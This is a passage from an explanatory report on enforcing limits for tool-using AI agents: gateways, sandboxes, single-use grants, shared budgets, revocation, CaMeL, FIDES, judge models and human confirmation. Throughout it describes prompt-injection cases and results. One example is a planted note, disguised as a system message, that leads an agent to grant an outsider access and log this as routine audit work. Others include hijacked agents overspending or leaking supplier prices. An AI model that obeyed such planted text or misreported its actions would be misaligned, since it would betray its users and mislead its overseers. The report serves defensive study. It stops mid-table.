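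Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced the removal of sessions, so each request now has to be self-contained. A server that needs to connect several calls can give the model an identifier, such as a basket number, to pass back as an ordinary argument. A hijacked agent could pass back somebody else's number, so the server has to check that the number belongs to the caller.

A protocol server is only one place to enforce a directive. Each of the usual places has access to different information:

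| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting service | The token, the arguments and the ledger | Tokens, the current state of a grant and its own rules | Actions on other systems |
| Tool gateway | The token, the tool and the arguments | Tokens, grants and rule sets | Calls that go around it, and facts held only in the ledger |
| Coding agent's permission settings | The tool's name and the text of commands | Rule sets | What a permitted program does once it starts |
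| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Rules and host-held capabilities for those resources | Amounts, invoice dates and the purpose of the task |
| WebAssembly runtime | Each call to a function that the host provides | Host-held capabilities and rule sets | Programs outside the runtime |

A gateway can run on a different machine from the agent, so an agent that damages its own machine cannot alter the rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests this arrangement with a real model that tried to run a forbidden shell command, read secrets, send data out through a web request and delete the audit log. The gateway blocked all four attempts, which shows that it works on the calls it receives. The test does not show that every action the agent could take had to go through the gateway.

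Permission settings in coding agents are easier to install because they work on the user's computer and need no change to the service. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a local checker that allows each call, blocks it or asks the user. In a small test by its developers, it blocked attempts to read private keys and asked before allowing software to be installed with administrator rights. Its one mistake was blocking the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. Like CapScope, such a checker cannot control what a permitted program does once it starts.

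An operating-system sandbox can check an agent's actions as they run, because programs must go through the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. They do this through requests called system calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) pauses each call until it has decided whether to allow it. If a test suite tries to upload a private key, AgentBouncer can refuse that operation and let the rest of the tests continue. A fixed profile settles common requests, and a language model judges the others from the task and the tool call. The model can consider whether the task needs an operation, but it may make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

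An action has lost most of its business meaning by the time it reaches the kernel. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, give the example of "investigate the failed deployment", which turns into file reads, new programs and network connections. Similarly, a $480 posting and a $740 posting both appear to the kernel as an encrypted connection to the same address. The kernel therefore can't enforce the manager's limit, but it can block every connection except the one to the gateway, which can enforce it.

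Many agent frameworks place the check in a *wrapper*, code that a developer puts around each tool, so any tool without one goes unchecked. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends having the Linux kernel inspect outgoing connections from the agent's group of processes. As a second choice, it recommends putting the agent on an isolated network whose only exit is the checker. Both methods cover only actions over the network, so local actions need a separate filter on system calls.

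WebAssembly is a format for running programs in isolation. A WebAssembly program can access files or the network only through functions that the host supplies. The runtime in *Governed MCP* supplies 18 of these functions, three of them for calling tools, and can check an agent's permissions inside each one. This works well for host-held capabilities, provided that the agent cannot also start an ordinary program outside the runtime.

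### Limits that the service does not understand

Under Mission-Bound Authorization, a service must refuse any request whose limits it cannot enforce, which may stop legitimate work. Suppose the company adds the field `disputed: false` to its tokens so the manager can handle disputed invoices herself. An older accounting service that does not recognize the field should refuse every posting until somebody upgrades the software.

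Under the standard for JSON Web Tokens, a widely used format, programs must ignore fields they don't understand unless the application requires otherwise. That default is dangerous when a field restricts an action, though harmless when it identifies an audit record. A token format therefore has to distinguish limits from information, so that an older service can refuse a request when it doesn't understand a limit.

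The company could also enforce the limit in a component that recognizes it. Its gateway could check whether an invoice is in dispute, block the call if so, and otherwise send the service a token without the new field. This is safe only if every posting goes through the gateway. If the company drops the field for convenience and nothing enforces the limit, the effect is the same as if the service ignored the field.

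A service that reads only coarse scopes, such as `journal-entries.write`, can't enforce the directive's restriction to the quarter, its ban on disputed invoices or its $500 limit. It would enforce only its own rules, such as the one that protects locked invoices.

The Model Context Protocol allows a partial remedy, because a server can require different scopes depending on a call's arguments. The accounting server could require an extra scope for adjustments of $500 or more, but every other limit would still need its own scope.

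Refusals can also prompt the agent's software to seek broader access. When a token lacks a required scope, the server's reply should name that scope. The protocol recommends that software acting for a user then request a new token with both the old and new scopes. If the authorization server issues that token without consulting the manager, the refusal only delays the $740 posting.

### How much time the checks take

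Evaluating the rules usually takes very little time. Starting a separate program, contacting another server or saving a reliable log can take much longer, as these measurements by the systems' developers show:

| System | What the developers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | A policy decision and two database writes | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
| AgentWall | A local policy decision | 0.198 ms on average |
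| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) | A search through 1,000 rules | 3.1 ms (median) |
| The same system | A search through 5,000 rules | 17.2 ms (median), with the slowest 5% above 108 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call* (2026) | A cloud service, excluding the client's network delay | 53 ms (median) |
| The same system | A local check that starts a Python program | 174 ms (median) |
| CATP | Loading rules, deciding and saving audit records to disk | About 85 ms (median) |

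The developers used different machines and workloads, so the table does not rank the products. The policy-search figures are close to a worst case, because the software read the rules in order and the matching rule was always last. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) also reports a time of about 0.016 ms for a policy operation, but warns that this is not the delay added relative to a system without checks.

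For operating-system checks, the total slowdown is more informative. *ActPlane* (2026) measured a slowdown of 1.9% when replaying an agent's work and 6.5% when compiling the Linux kernel, with 32 rules active. The agent's work slowed less because the agent spent much of its time waiting for the model, which took 2 to 10 seconds a turn according to the paper. None of the rules matched during these tests, so the figures exclude the time needed to respond to a violation.

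If each check took as long as CATP's, an invoice agent that made 200 postings would spend about 17 seconds on checks. That is tolerable for one reconciliation, but the CATP checker handled only about four calls a second, so a company with hundreds of agents would need more capacity.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit each of three ways to save time on checks: skipping low-stakes calls, reusing earlier decisions and checking calls in batches. For example, an earlier approval for invoice 2041 should not apply after an auditor has locked the invoice. *Faramesh* permits reuse only if neither the policy version nor the relevant facts have changed. The survey suggests a quick check for calls that are demonstrably low-risk and a slower, full check for the rest, which an attacker could flood with borderline calls.

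### What researchers found on deployed servers

Many public servers do not perform even the first check. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for Model Context Protocol servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones.

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
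| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row somewhat overstates the harm. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave anybody access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers then tested the logins of 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. In 96.6% of the servers, the problems included *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new application register itself without human involvement. The July revision keeps that feature only for compatibility with older systems.

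Better-protected servers were less likely to be among these 119, because the researchers could test only servers that offered automatic registration and let them complete a login, and they excluded 316 with strict company access controls. The study examined logins, not tool arguments, so it does not show how many servers would enforce a $500 limit.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines whether tools check authorization on every call. It groups the unsafe tools into those that never check, those that rely on an earlier authorization, and those whose checks during a run are incomplete or inconsistent. The paper concludes that the weakness is systemic, not confined to immature servers or one category. A tool that relies on an earlier authorization may let one caller use access that the server granted to another, even if the first caller's token passed every check.

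## Single use, budgets, expiry and revocation

The accounting service can check a directive correctly and still carry out an action it should refuse, because time passes between the decision and the posting. Suppose the gateway approves a $480 adjustment to invoice 2041 at 14:02, but the posting waits in a queue until 14:20. In those 18 minutes, several things could make the decision out of date:

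- The agent rereads the invoice and changes the amount to $495.
- The decision relied on a statement that the invoice was not under audit, and that statement expires at 14:12.
- The finance department publishes a new policy version that lowers the limit to $250.
- The manager withdraws her approval.

The signature on the original approval remains valid in all four cases, so the service has to compare the approval with the current facts.

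### EBL-Core's single-use grants

EBL-Core, the specification from Wu and colleagues for checking high-risk actions, separates the record of a decision from the authority to act on it. The *Execution Release Contract* is the record, and the *Execution Grant* carries the authority. An action goes through five steps:

1. The agent's software settles every detail of one action. "An adjustment of up to $500" is not specific enough, because someone would still have to choose the amount after the decision.
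2. A decision point allows or denies the action. It also produces a *derivation*, a record of its reasoning that another program can verify.
3. The system creates the contract. This contains hashes of the intent, the action, the evidence, the derivation and the relevant context, along with the policy versions and a validity period. Holding the contract does not permit anyone to do anything.
4. If the decision was "allow" and the contract passes verification, an issuer creates a grant for that exact action.
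5. The agent's software *redeems* the grant. The enforcement point compares the current facts with the contract, runs the action and marks the grant as consumed.

A grant that nobody has redeemed can also expire or be revoked. Once it is consumed, expired or revoked, nobody can use it again.

Step 5 must happen as one indivisible operation. If the service checked the grant and posted the adjustment a moment later, the manager could revoke the grant in between. Two copies of the same request could also both pass the check before the service marked the grant as consumed. A unique number in the grant does not by itself prevent this double use, because two servers might each accept the same number unless they share a record of which grants are still usable.

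The paper's worked example is a request to transfer at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to an approved recipient named Alice. The agent's software chooses 7,500. The organization's policies require evidence that Alice is on the approved list, the account has enough money and enough people have approved the transfer. All the evidence is valid, so the system issues a grant. If someone then changes the recipient to Bob, the hash of the action no longer matches and redemption fails. Redemption also fails if the approval record expires first.

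In EBL-Core, any new policy version invalidates the grant, even if the new policy would still allow the action. So does any change in the recorded context, which in the example includes the account balance and the ledger's version number. A small deposit would therefore invalidate the grant, although Alice could still afford the transfer. If the contracts for invoice adjustments recorded the version of the entire ledger, every posting would invalidate all the other waiting grants. Recording only the state of invoice 2041 would avoid most of that disruption, but the designer would have to know which other facts could affect the decision. After a grant is invalidated, the action may still be allowed, but the system has to make a new decision, which need not involve the manager unless her approval has expired.

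Wu and colleagues tested a small Python implementation. It matched the specification in 34 fixed cases, which covered malformed requests, policy violations and different states of the evidence, and in 15 further checks on contracts and grants. They then ran 100 trials in which 32 simultaneous requests tried to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, they ran a revocation and a redemption at the same time. All 100 ended in a valid state, and no action took place after a revocation.

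These results show that the rules can be implemented in software, but a real deployment would be harder. The program kept its grants in memory and used a lock to handle one change at a time. A company with several servers would need a shared database that kept the grants through a restart. The protected action was a test effect inside the same program, so the program could easily perform it in the same step as the change to the grant. A gateway usually cannot do that when the action takes place in an accounting service run by another company. The tests covered only financial transfers, and nobody outside the project has reported building a compatible system. All four authors work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a Chinese company.

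### Ten postings of $499

On the reading used so far, the manager's limit applies to each posting. Ten postings of $499 all satisfy "under $500" and together move $4,990. Single-use grants do not prevent this, because a policy that allows the first posting will also allow the tenth under a new grant. A limit of ten calls would keep the total below $5,000, but it would also stop the agent after ten corrections of $2.

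A cumulative limit needs a running total that every enforcement point can consult. A signed token cannot hold that total, because its contents are fixed at signing and every copy shows the same balance. *Mission Declaration v0.1*, a specification for signed descriptions of tasks, therefore keeps current spending in the verifier's records. In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) calls a signed budget without such records "replayable budget metadata".

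Parallel agents can overspend even when they share a record. Suppose the manager sets a total limit of $2,000 and her agents have already used $1,700. Two helpers each want to post $250:

| Order | Helper A | Helper B | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total | | $1,700 |
| 2 | | Reads the total | $1,700 |
| 3 | Posts $250 | | $1,950 |
| 4 | | Posts $250 | $2,200 |

Each helper calculated that their own posting would bring the total to $1,950. If twenty helpers had read the total at the same moment, they could have raised it to $6,700.

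Schrock's individual Internet-Draft prevents this by reserving money before an agent acts. A shared store calculates the remaining budget as:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

When helper A asks for $250, the store uses a single transaction to check that at least $250 remains and reserve it. That leaves $50, so the store refuses helper B before helper B posts anything. After helper A posts successfully, the store moves the $250 from "reserved" to "consumed".

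Every amount must be positive, so for ledger adjustments the system would have to count a correction of −$499 as $499 of the budget. If it used the net total, an agent could alternate between +$499 and −$499 indefinitely without reaching the limit.

Sometimes the agent's software cannot tell whether an action succeeded. If the accounting service stops responding after helper A sends its posting, the entry may or may not be in the ledger. Retrying as a new operation could post it twice, so the software has to look up the original operation. If nobody can prove the posting never happened, the store counts the $250 as spent. A few such failures could exhaust the budget early and stop legitimate work, but Schrock considers that safer than letting an agent spend the same money twice.

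The same method works when one agent gives part of its budget to another. The store deducts the child's share from the parent's balance before it registers the child's permission. The travel agent in the earlier example could not promise its whole $5,000 to each of three agents, because the first allocation would use it up.

All the agents have to use the same store, because two offices with separate records could each approve the last $250. Schrock, who works at EMILIA Protocol, Inc., does not claim to prevent overspending offline or across separate stores. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a September revision, renames the stages but still refuses overspending and charges for uncertain outcomes.

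Mission-Bound Authorization leaves cumulative limits to an experimental companion draft, because McGuinness wanted the main draft to include only limits that a named party enforces. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* describes a `max_budget` field and has the decision point reserve or charge the amount before each consequential action. McGuinness also warns against approval screens that imply a limit is enforced when it is not. If the manager's screen shows "total under $2,000" but no component tracks the total, her agents can exceed $2,000 without failing any check.

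### Offline checks and immediate revocation

An accounting service that verifies tokens offline cannot detect that the manager has cancelled the task, so it accepts a token until the token expires. If a token lasts *L* minutes, the agent can keep working for up to *L* minutes after the revocation, or *L*/2 on average if the revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life.

The difference between a five-minute token and a one-hour token can be large. Suppose a hijacked agent posts $499 every ten seconds and the authorization server refuses to renew its token after the revocation:

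| | Five-minute token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after revocation | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Most postings in that time | 30 | 360 |
| Most money moved | $14,970 | $179,640 |
| Average money moved | $7,485 | $89,820 |
| Tokens needed for an eight-hour day | 96 | 8 |

The $2,000 budget would limit the loss far more than either expiry time. But enforcing it requires contact with the shared store, so the service could no longer work offline. The service could check for revocation in the same request, and Schrock's store refuses to reserve money for a revoked permission.

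Without a shared budget, a company can shorten the delay in three main ways:

| Method | How the service learns of a revocation | Longest delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status list | It regularly downloads a list showing which tokens the issuer has cancelled | The time between downloads, plus any delay in updating the list | The service may rely on an old copy |
| Introspection | It asks the authorization server about the token on each request | The time between the answer and the action | Every request depends on the server |
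| Pushed signal | The server sends it a message when someone revokes the task | The delivery time, or the rest of the token's life if the message is lost | The server must know whom to notify and confirm delivery |

A status list suits services that are sometimes offline. *Mission Declaration* lets a disconnected verifier accept a stored task description if it also has the issuer's key and a stored status list. If the service downloaded the list every minute, the hijacked agent could make about six more postings, worth $2,994. The service also needs a maximum age for its copy, or an attacker could keep a revoked token working by blocking the downloads.

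When the authorization server is unavailable, introspection can't confirm that a token is still valid. Refusing every request stops legitimate work, but accepting them lets revoked tokens keep working until the outage ends. For small ledger corrections, refusing is probably better, since most of them can wait.

Introspection is optional in the Mission proposal, and a companion draft covers pushed signals. If the accounting service uses introspection, it must still check that the caller holds the token's private key, because the authorization server does not check this. It must also refuse if the Mission state is anything other than `active`. That rule protects older services if a later version adds a state such as "paused".

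None of these methods reverses entries the agent has already posted. Revoking a task also may not stop an agent that is already working on it. In a post on AAuth, the competing protocol with its own mission object, McGuinness notes that stopping the agent still depends on token lifetimes, support for revocation and how the system runs actions.

### Widening a task partway through

McGuinness requires a new approval for anything broader than the original Mission, including a longer duration or a looser limit. The new approval creates either a separate Mission or a successor to the old one. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* also requires a new approval to raise a budget, because the hash of the approved proposal covers the original amount.

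It is not always clear whether a request goes beyond the task. *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* describes an agent preparing a customer's renewal that discovers it needs billing history from another organization's system. OAuth may let the agent find that system, establish trust and obtain a valid token, but somebody still has to decide whether the user's approval to prepare the renewal included the billing history.

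A broad permission can also grow without a new approval. The Mission format lets a server approve a family of actions, such as `invoices.*`, which covers every action whose name begins with `invoices.`. If the accounting provider later adds `invoices.delete`, the permission will cover that too. McGuinness advises servers to treat such families as high-risk and requires the approval screen to show how broad they are.

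Asking for approval more often would catch more of these changes, but it takes people's time and attention. Reviewing 200 postings at ten seconds each would take the manager about 33 minutes. She might also start approving prompts without reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

Yan's experiment provides some indirect evidence. People who decided on every action blocked slightly more of the excessive ones than people who saw only the ones a model referred to them. The extra prompts did not seem to make people less careful, but 18 decisions in a simulation are far fewer than a manager might face in a week of supervising agents. People also approved many excessive actions when they saw few prompts, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to make their approvals reliable.

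Software can handle many changes without prompting the manager. When a change in an account balance invalidates a grant, software can check the new balance. Progent's solver can approve a narrower rule automatically and refer only broader ones to a person. Prompts are better reserved for requests that would give an agent new authority, with the additional permissions clearly marked.

### Resources the agent acquires

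An agent can gain new authority without any change to its directive, because a permitted action may return a credential, an account or a computer that can do more than the task allows. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order is valid and within budget, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes because none covers what the machine can do.

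A budget does not solve this. In another of their examples, an agent is allowed only one active worker but signs up for four under different names. The workers are free, so a spending limit has no effect. In a third, the agent gets a refund for a credential that still works. The refund restores its budget, so it could buy a second credential and hold both.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource until a separate program has examined it. A *broker*, software between the agent and the provider, receives the resource so that the agent never holds the raw credential. The broker uses authenticated records from the provider to work out what the resource can do. An activation check compares those powers with the task's limits and with everything else the agent holds. The check can enforce a rule that an agent may have access to sensitive data or permission to publish outside the company,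 but not both. If the check succeeds, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, which checks the permission again at each use.

The broker also makes revocation more effective. Cancelling a Mission stops the authorization server from issuing tokens for it, but does not close an account that the agent has opened with another provider. If the agent holds only a handle for that account, the broker can refuse the agent's next request.

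In tests of the rules, Zhu and Wang's system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In tests with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang, who both work at Accentrust, defined the cases themselves. Their safety proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that the provider's records are authentic and complete enough to show what the resource can do.

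Some cloud providers already offer part of this protection. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular role to it. But Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five sources and found that no unit contained everything the activation check would need. A company would therefore have to work out the missing details for each provider its agents could use.

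## Actions that are permitted but not intended

Suppose every mechanism described so far works. No agent has altered the manager's directive, every posting goes through a check, and the directive is still in force. It is tempting to conclude that the ledger now contains what she wanted:

1. The directive expresses the manager's intent.
2. Every action the agent took satisfies the directive.
3. Therefore, the result is what she intended.

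Three cases from the invoice task each break this argument in a different place.

In the first, the agent finds that the company recorded $480 too little for a repair and posts the difference. The invoice is from August and the amount is within the limit, but the agent charges the entry to the marketing account instead of maintenance. The accounting service accepts the entry because the directive does not mention accounts. The first premise is false here, because the manager assumed that entries would go to the right accounts and nobody wrote that down. A better directive could tie each supplier to its usual account. But if one supplier both repairs machines and prints brochures, somebody has to read the invoice to know which account is right.

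In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu expect this kind of gap to persist. A credential can authorize a class of actions without capturing the conditions and purposes behind the approval.

In the second case, the manager also lets the agent email suppliers about discrepancies. The agent reads Northwind's invoices, then includes Northwind's prices in an email to a competing supplier. Both calls satisfy the directive, so the second premise is true. But that premise covers only one call at a time, and the harm comes from the second call disclosing what the first call read. The agent with permissions from two directors could leak an invoice in the same way, but here a single directive permits both calls.

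In the third example, a supplier bills the company twice for one $480 delivery. The ledger contains only one charge, so the agent posts a second to make it match the invoices. The directive accurately reflects the manager's words and no data has leaked, so both premises hold. The conclusion is still false, because companies reconcile invoices partly to catch double billing, and the agent has concealed an instance of it. A directive limits what the agent may do but does not ensure that its actions serve the task's purpose, and even an agent that did nothing would satisfy it.

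Such failures can happen without an attacker. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any planted instructions, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and two systems that check an agent's plan against security policies. In 22 of the tasks, both systems permitted a plan that did not accomplish what the user had asked. A stronger model would probably plan better, and an unfinished task is often harmless.

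### CaMeL

One reply is to control where information goes as well as which tools the agent calls. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose the manager asks the agent to email the supplier of invoice 2041 about an error. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A *privileged* model reads the manager's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
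2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and returns only a value of the requested type.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values computed from an untrusted value are also untrusted.
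5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice(2041)
address = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the supplier's email address in: {invoice}",
    EmailAddress
)
send_email(address, "Please check the total on invoice 2041.")
```

A planted instruction in the invoice cannot add a payment to this program, because the model that wrote the program never receives the invoice. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter then blocks the email. AgentCap's check on argument provenance serves a similar purpose, but CaMeL's labels follow a value through every step of the program.

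The same policy would block a legitimate email, because the supplier's real address also comes from the invoice. To send it, the program would have to look up the address in a register that suppliers cannot edit.

CaMeL can stop the leak in the second case. Northwind's prices would have a label permitting only the finance team and Northwind to read them, so the interpreter would refuse to send them to a competitor. It would catch the wrong account only if the account came from untrusted text and the policy protected that argument. If the privileged model chose the wrong account itself, the labels would satisfy the policy. The duplicate charge would also pass. Its amount comes from a supplier's invoice, as do the amounts of nearly all legitimate adjustments, so a policy that rejected such amounts would stop the whole task.

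Three sets of researchers have run CaMeL on AgentDojo while testing systems of their own. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it with and without attacks:

| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Not tested | 49 of 97 (50.5%) |

Very few attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it left about 50% to 70% of ordinary tasks unfinished. In the *Kairos* test, Progent allowed more attacks than CaMeL (5.4%) and completed about twice as many tasks (82.1%). *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL's released code to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused some of the failures. In the third test, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 harmless tasks, and the 22 bad plans account for most of the other failures.

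CaMeL's tracking can also miss values that depend on untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such systems, gives an example in which CaMeL never marks a value as untrusted because the program does not take the branch that would change it. Suppose a variable starts as "normal" and the program changes it to "urgent" if a supplier requests that in a note. If the supplier doesn't, CaMeL leaves the variable's trust label unchanged, even though the value "normal" now reveals that the note contained no such request.

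CaMeL's policies also judge each call when it happens, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, turns the program into a map of its possible paths and examines them before any tool runs. A rule for the invoice task might be:

Always(mismatch found ⇒ Eventually(corrected or reported))

If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair its program. The researchers tested CaMeLoT with a simulated security analyst and seven deliberately unsafe plans. It caught all seven, including one that never isolated an infected computer, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test shows what the added logic makes possible but doesn't measure how often agents need it.

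These rules come closer to the purpose of a task, because they can require an action as well as forbid one. But they would still allow the duplicate charge, since the agent did correct the mismatch. To prevent it, somebody would have to think of a rule such as "check for an earlier invoice with the same delivery number".

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program without seeing the data, which makes some tasks awkward or impossible. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one call at a time. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the labels combine too:

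- The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are.
- readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The conversation itself has a label, which covers everything the model has read in it. FIDES enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted conversation, and a stricter version of this policy also requires the action's arguments to be trusted. The agent may send data to a group of recipients *R* only if all of them are permitted to read it (*R* ⊆ readers(data)).

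Under these rules alone, reading one supplier's invoice would make the conversation untrusted and end the agent's ability to post anything. FIDES avoids this by hiding the invoice text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the agent act on such an answer, because an attacker who controls it controls only one bit. But one bit can still matter, since a dishonest supplier could keep a charge in place by causing the isolated model to answer "no" to "Has the supplier withdrawn this charge?"

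On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, FIDES allowed 21. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
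| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of the remaining failures were by design. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, but FIDES does not let an untrusted file trigger a payment.

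The figure of zero depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues reviewed the successes by hand and discounted some kinds. These included actions that the policy allowed, such as certain Slack messages, and attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its tool calls. For instance, an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the user's manager. The policies allow this even though the user did not ask for it.

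In another test, a user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the hidden descriptions of the transactions. It guessed that a transaction was suspicious from its large amount and changed the password, which violated no policy.

The developers also labelled as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so its labels would be less accurate. FIDES also does not prevent leaks through the agent's choices. If the agent emails a supplier only when the company is short of cash, the email's arrival reveals the shortage, whatever its text. To prevent such leaks completely, the company would have to bar the agent from nearly all outside communication once it had read anything confidential.

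*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this work to groups of agents. It adds a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and compares agents that each run CaMeL separately with a system designed to connect them.

### Asking a second model

A second language model could check whether each proposed call serves the manager's request. Unlike a label or a fixed rule, it might detect the duplicate charge if it were given both invoices and the delivery record.

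False alarms are one difficulty. In Yan's experiment, the model that caught all 7 excessive actions also referred 3 of the 11 legitimate ones to the user. Most of an agent's calls are legitimate, so even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a burden. If 10 calls in 1,000 are unintended, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce about 50 false alarms for 9 real catches, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

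Attacks on the judge are a greater worry. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, where all 13 frontier models complied with some of the 272,000 injection attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The paper also cites a second benchmark, TRAP, where the rate was 13% to 43% for six models. These figures are for models working as agents, and a model with the narrower job of judging may resist better.

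An agent and a judge are unlikely to fail independently. An attacker can write one note for both models to read, and text that has already fooled the agent is more likely than average to fool a similar model. If each failed 8.5% of the time, both would probably fail together more often than the 0.7% expected from independent failures.

The judge could instead see only the manager's request and the proposed call. This keeps the invoice text away from the judge, unless the agent copies some into an argument such as a memo. But it removes the facts that would reveal a wrong account or a duplicate charge. An operator could supply those facts from records that suppliers can't edit, such as the register of deliveries. Someone would then have to decide in advance which records matter, and that is much of the work of writing a rule.

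A judge is safest when it can only add refusals. If its approval can override a fixed rule, an attacker who fools it gains new permissions. If the rule and the judge must both allow a call, the attacker gains nothing beyond what the directive already allowed, and the company loses only the legitimate calls that the judge wrongly refuses.

### Asking a person

The third reply is to have the manager confirm the action, since she knows why she wanted it. Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, a Databricks blog post, combine confirmation with fixed rules in Omnigent, an open-source system for controlling agents. In their example, an agent has tools to read a table, update a dashboard and give someone access to a table. A user asks it to check the quality of a customer table and post a summary. A field in the table contains a planted note, disguised as a system message, that asks the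 agent to give an outside "auditor" access.

Without Omnigent's policy, the agent granted the access and logged it as routine audit work. With the policy, Omnigent let the agent read the table, asked a person before allowing the dashboard update, and blocked the access grant. The user had approved these three rules at the start, and the agent could not loosen them.

This is one demonstration by the product's vendor. It shows a set of allowed actions blocking something outside the task, which is easier than judging an action inside it. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the declared purpose does not control what passes through the permitted actions. If the planted note had told the agent to report that the data was perfect, the dashboard update would have depended on whether the person approving it knew the report was false.

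The value of confirmation therefore depends on what the person sees. A prompt that reads "Post $480 to invoice 2041?" gives the manager no reason to refuse any of the bad entries. She would need to see the account beside the supplier's usual one to catch the wrong account, the full message and list of recipients to catch the leak, and both invoices and the delivery record to catch the duplicate. The software should take these details from the records and the actual call, because a hijacked agent could describe either one misleadingly. Showing this much for every posting would cause the approval fatigue discussed earlier, so confirmation suits rare and serious actions better than routine corrections.

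### Declarations of intent

Two Internet-Drafts propose to put the intent itself into a machine-readable record. Despite similar names, they record different things.

*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) proposes a signed token that a gate must check before each action. In the token, a person or organization, called the principal, declares what the agent may do. The draft's example permits trading US shares within a window of trading hours, in orders of up to $5 million. The token is valid for 512 seconds by default, and any agent that passes on permissions must narrow them.

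These contents specify an action, a scope and limits, but not why the principal wants the trades. An Intent Token is therefore a capability token under another name. A token for the invoice task could contain the quarter and the $500 limit, and all three bad outcomes would still satisfy it. Williams claims only that the token blocks out-of-scope actions, whoever prompted them. The validation section describes eight rounds of research that Grok, xAI's chatbot, reviewed, but no test of the token against attacks.

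In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the agent writes a declaration for every request, stating the action it wants to take, its goal, its reasoning, its confidence from 0 to 1 and whether it thinks a person should decide. An enforcement component signs and logs the declaration before evaluating the request. After an action runs, the component compares the action's name with the declared name. If the two differ by even one character, it stops the session until a person has investigated.

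| | Intent Token | Intent Declaration |
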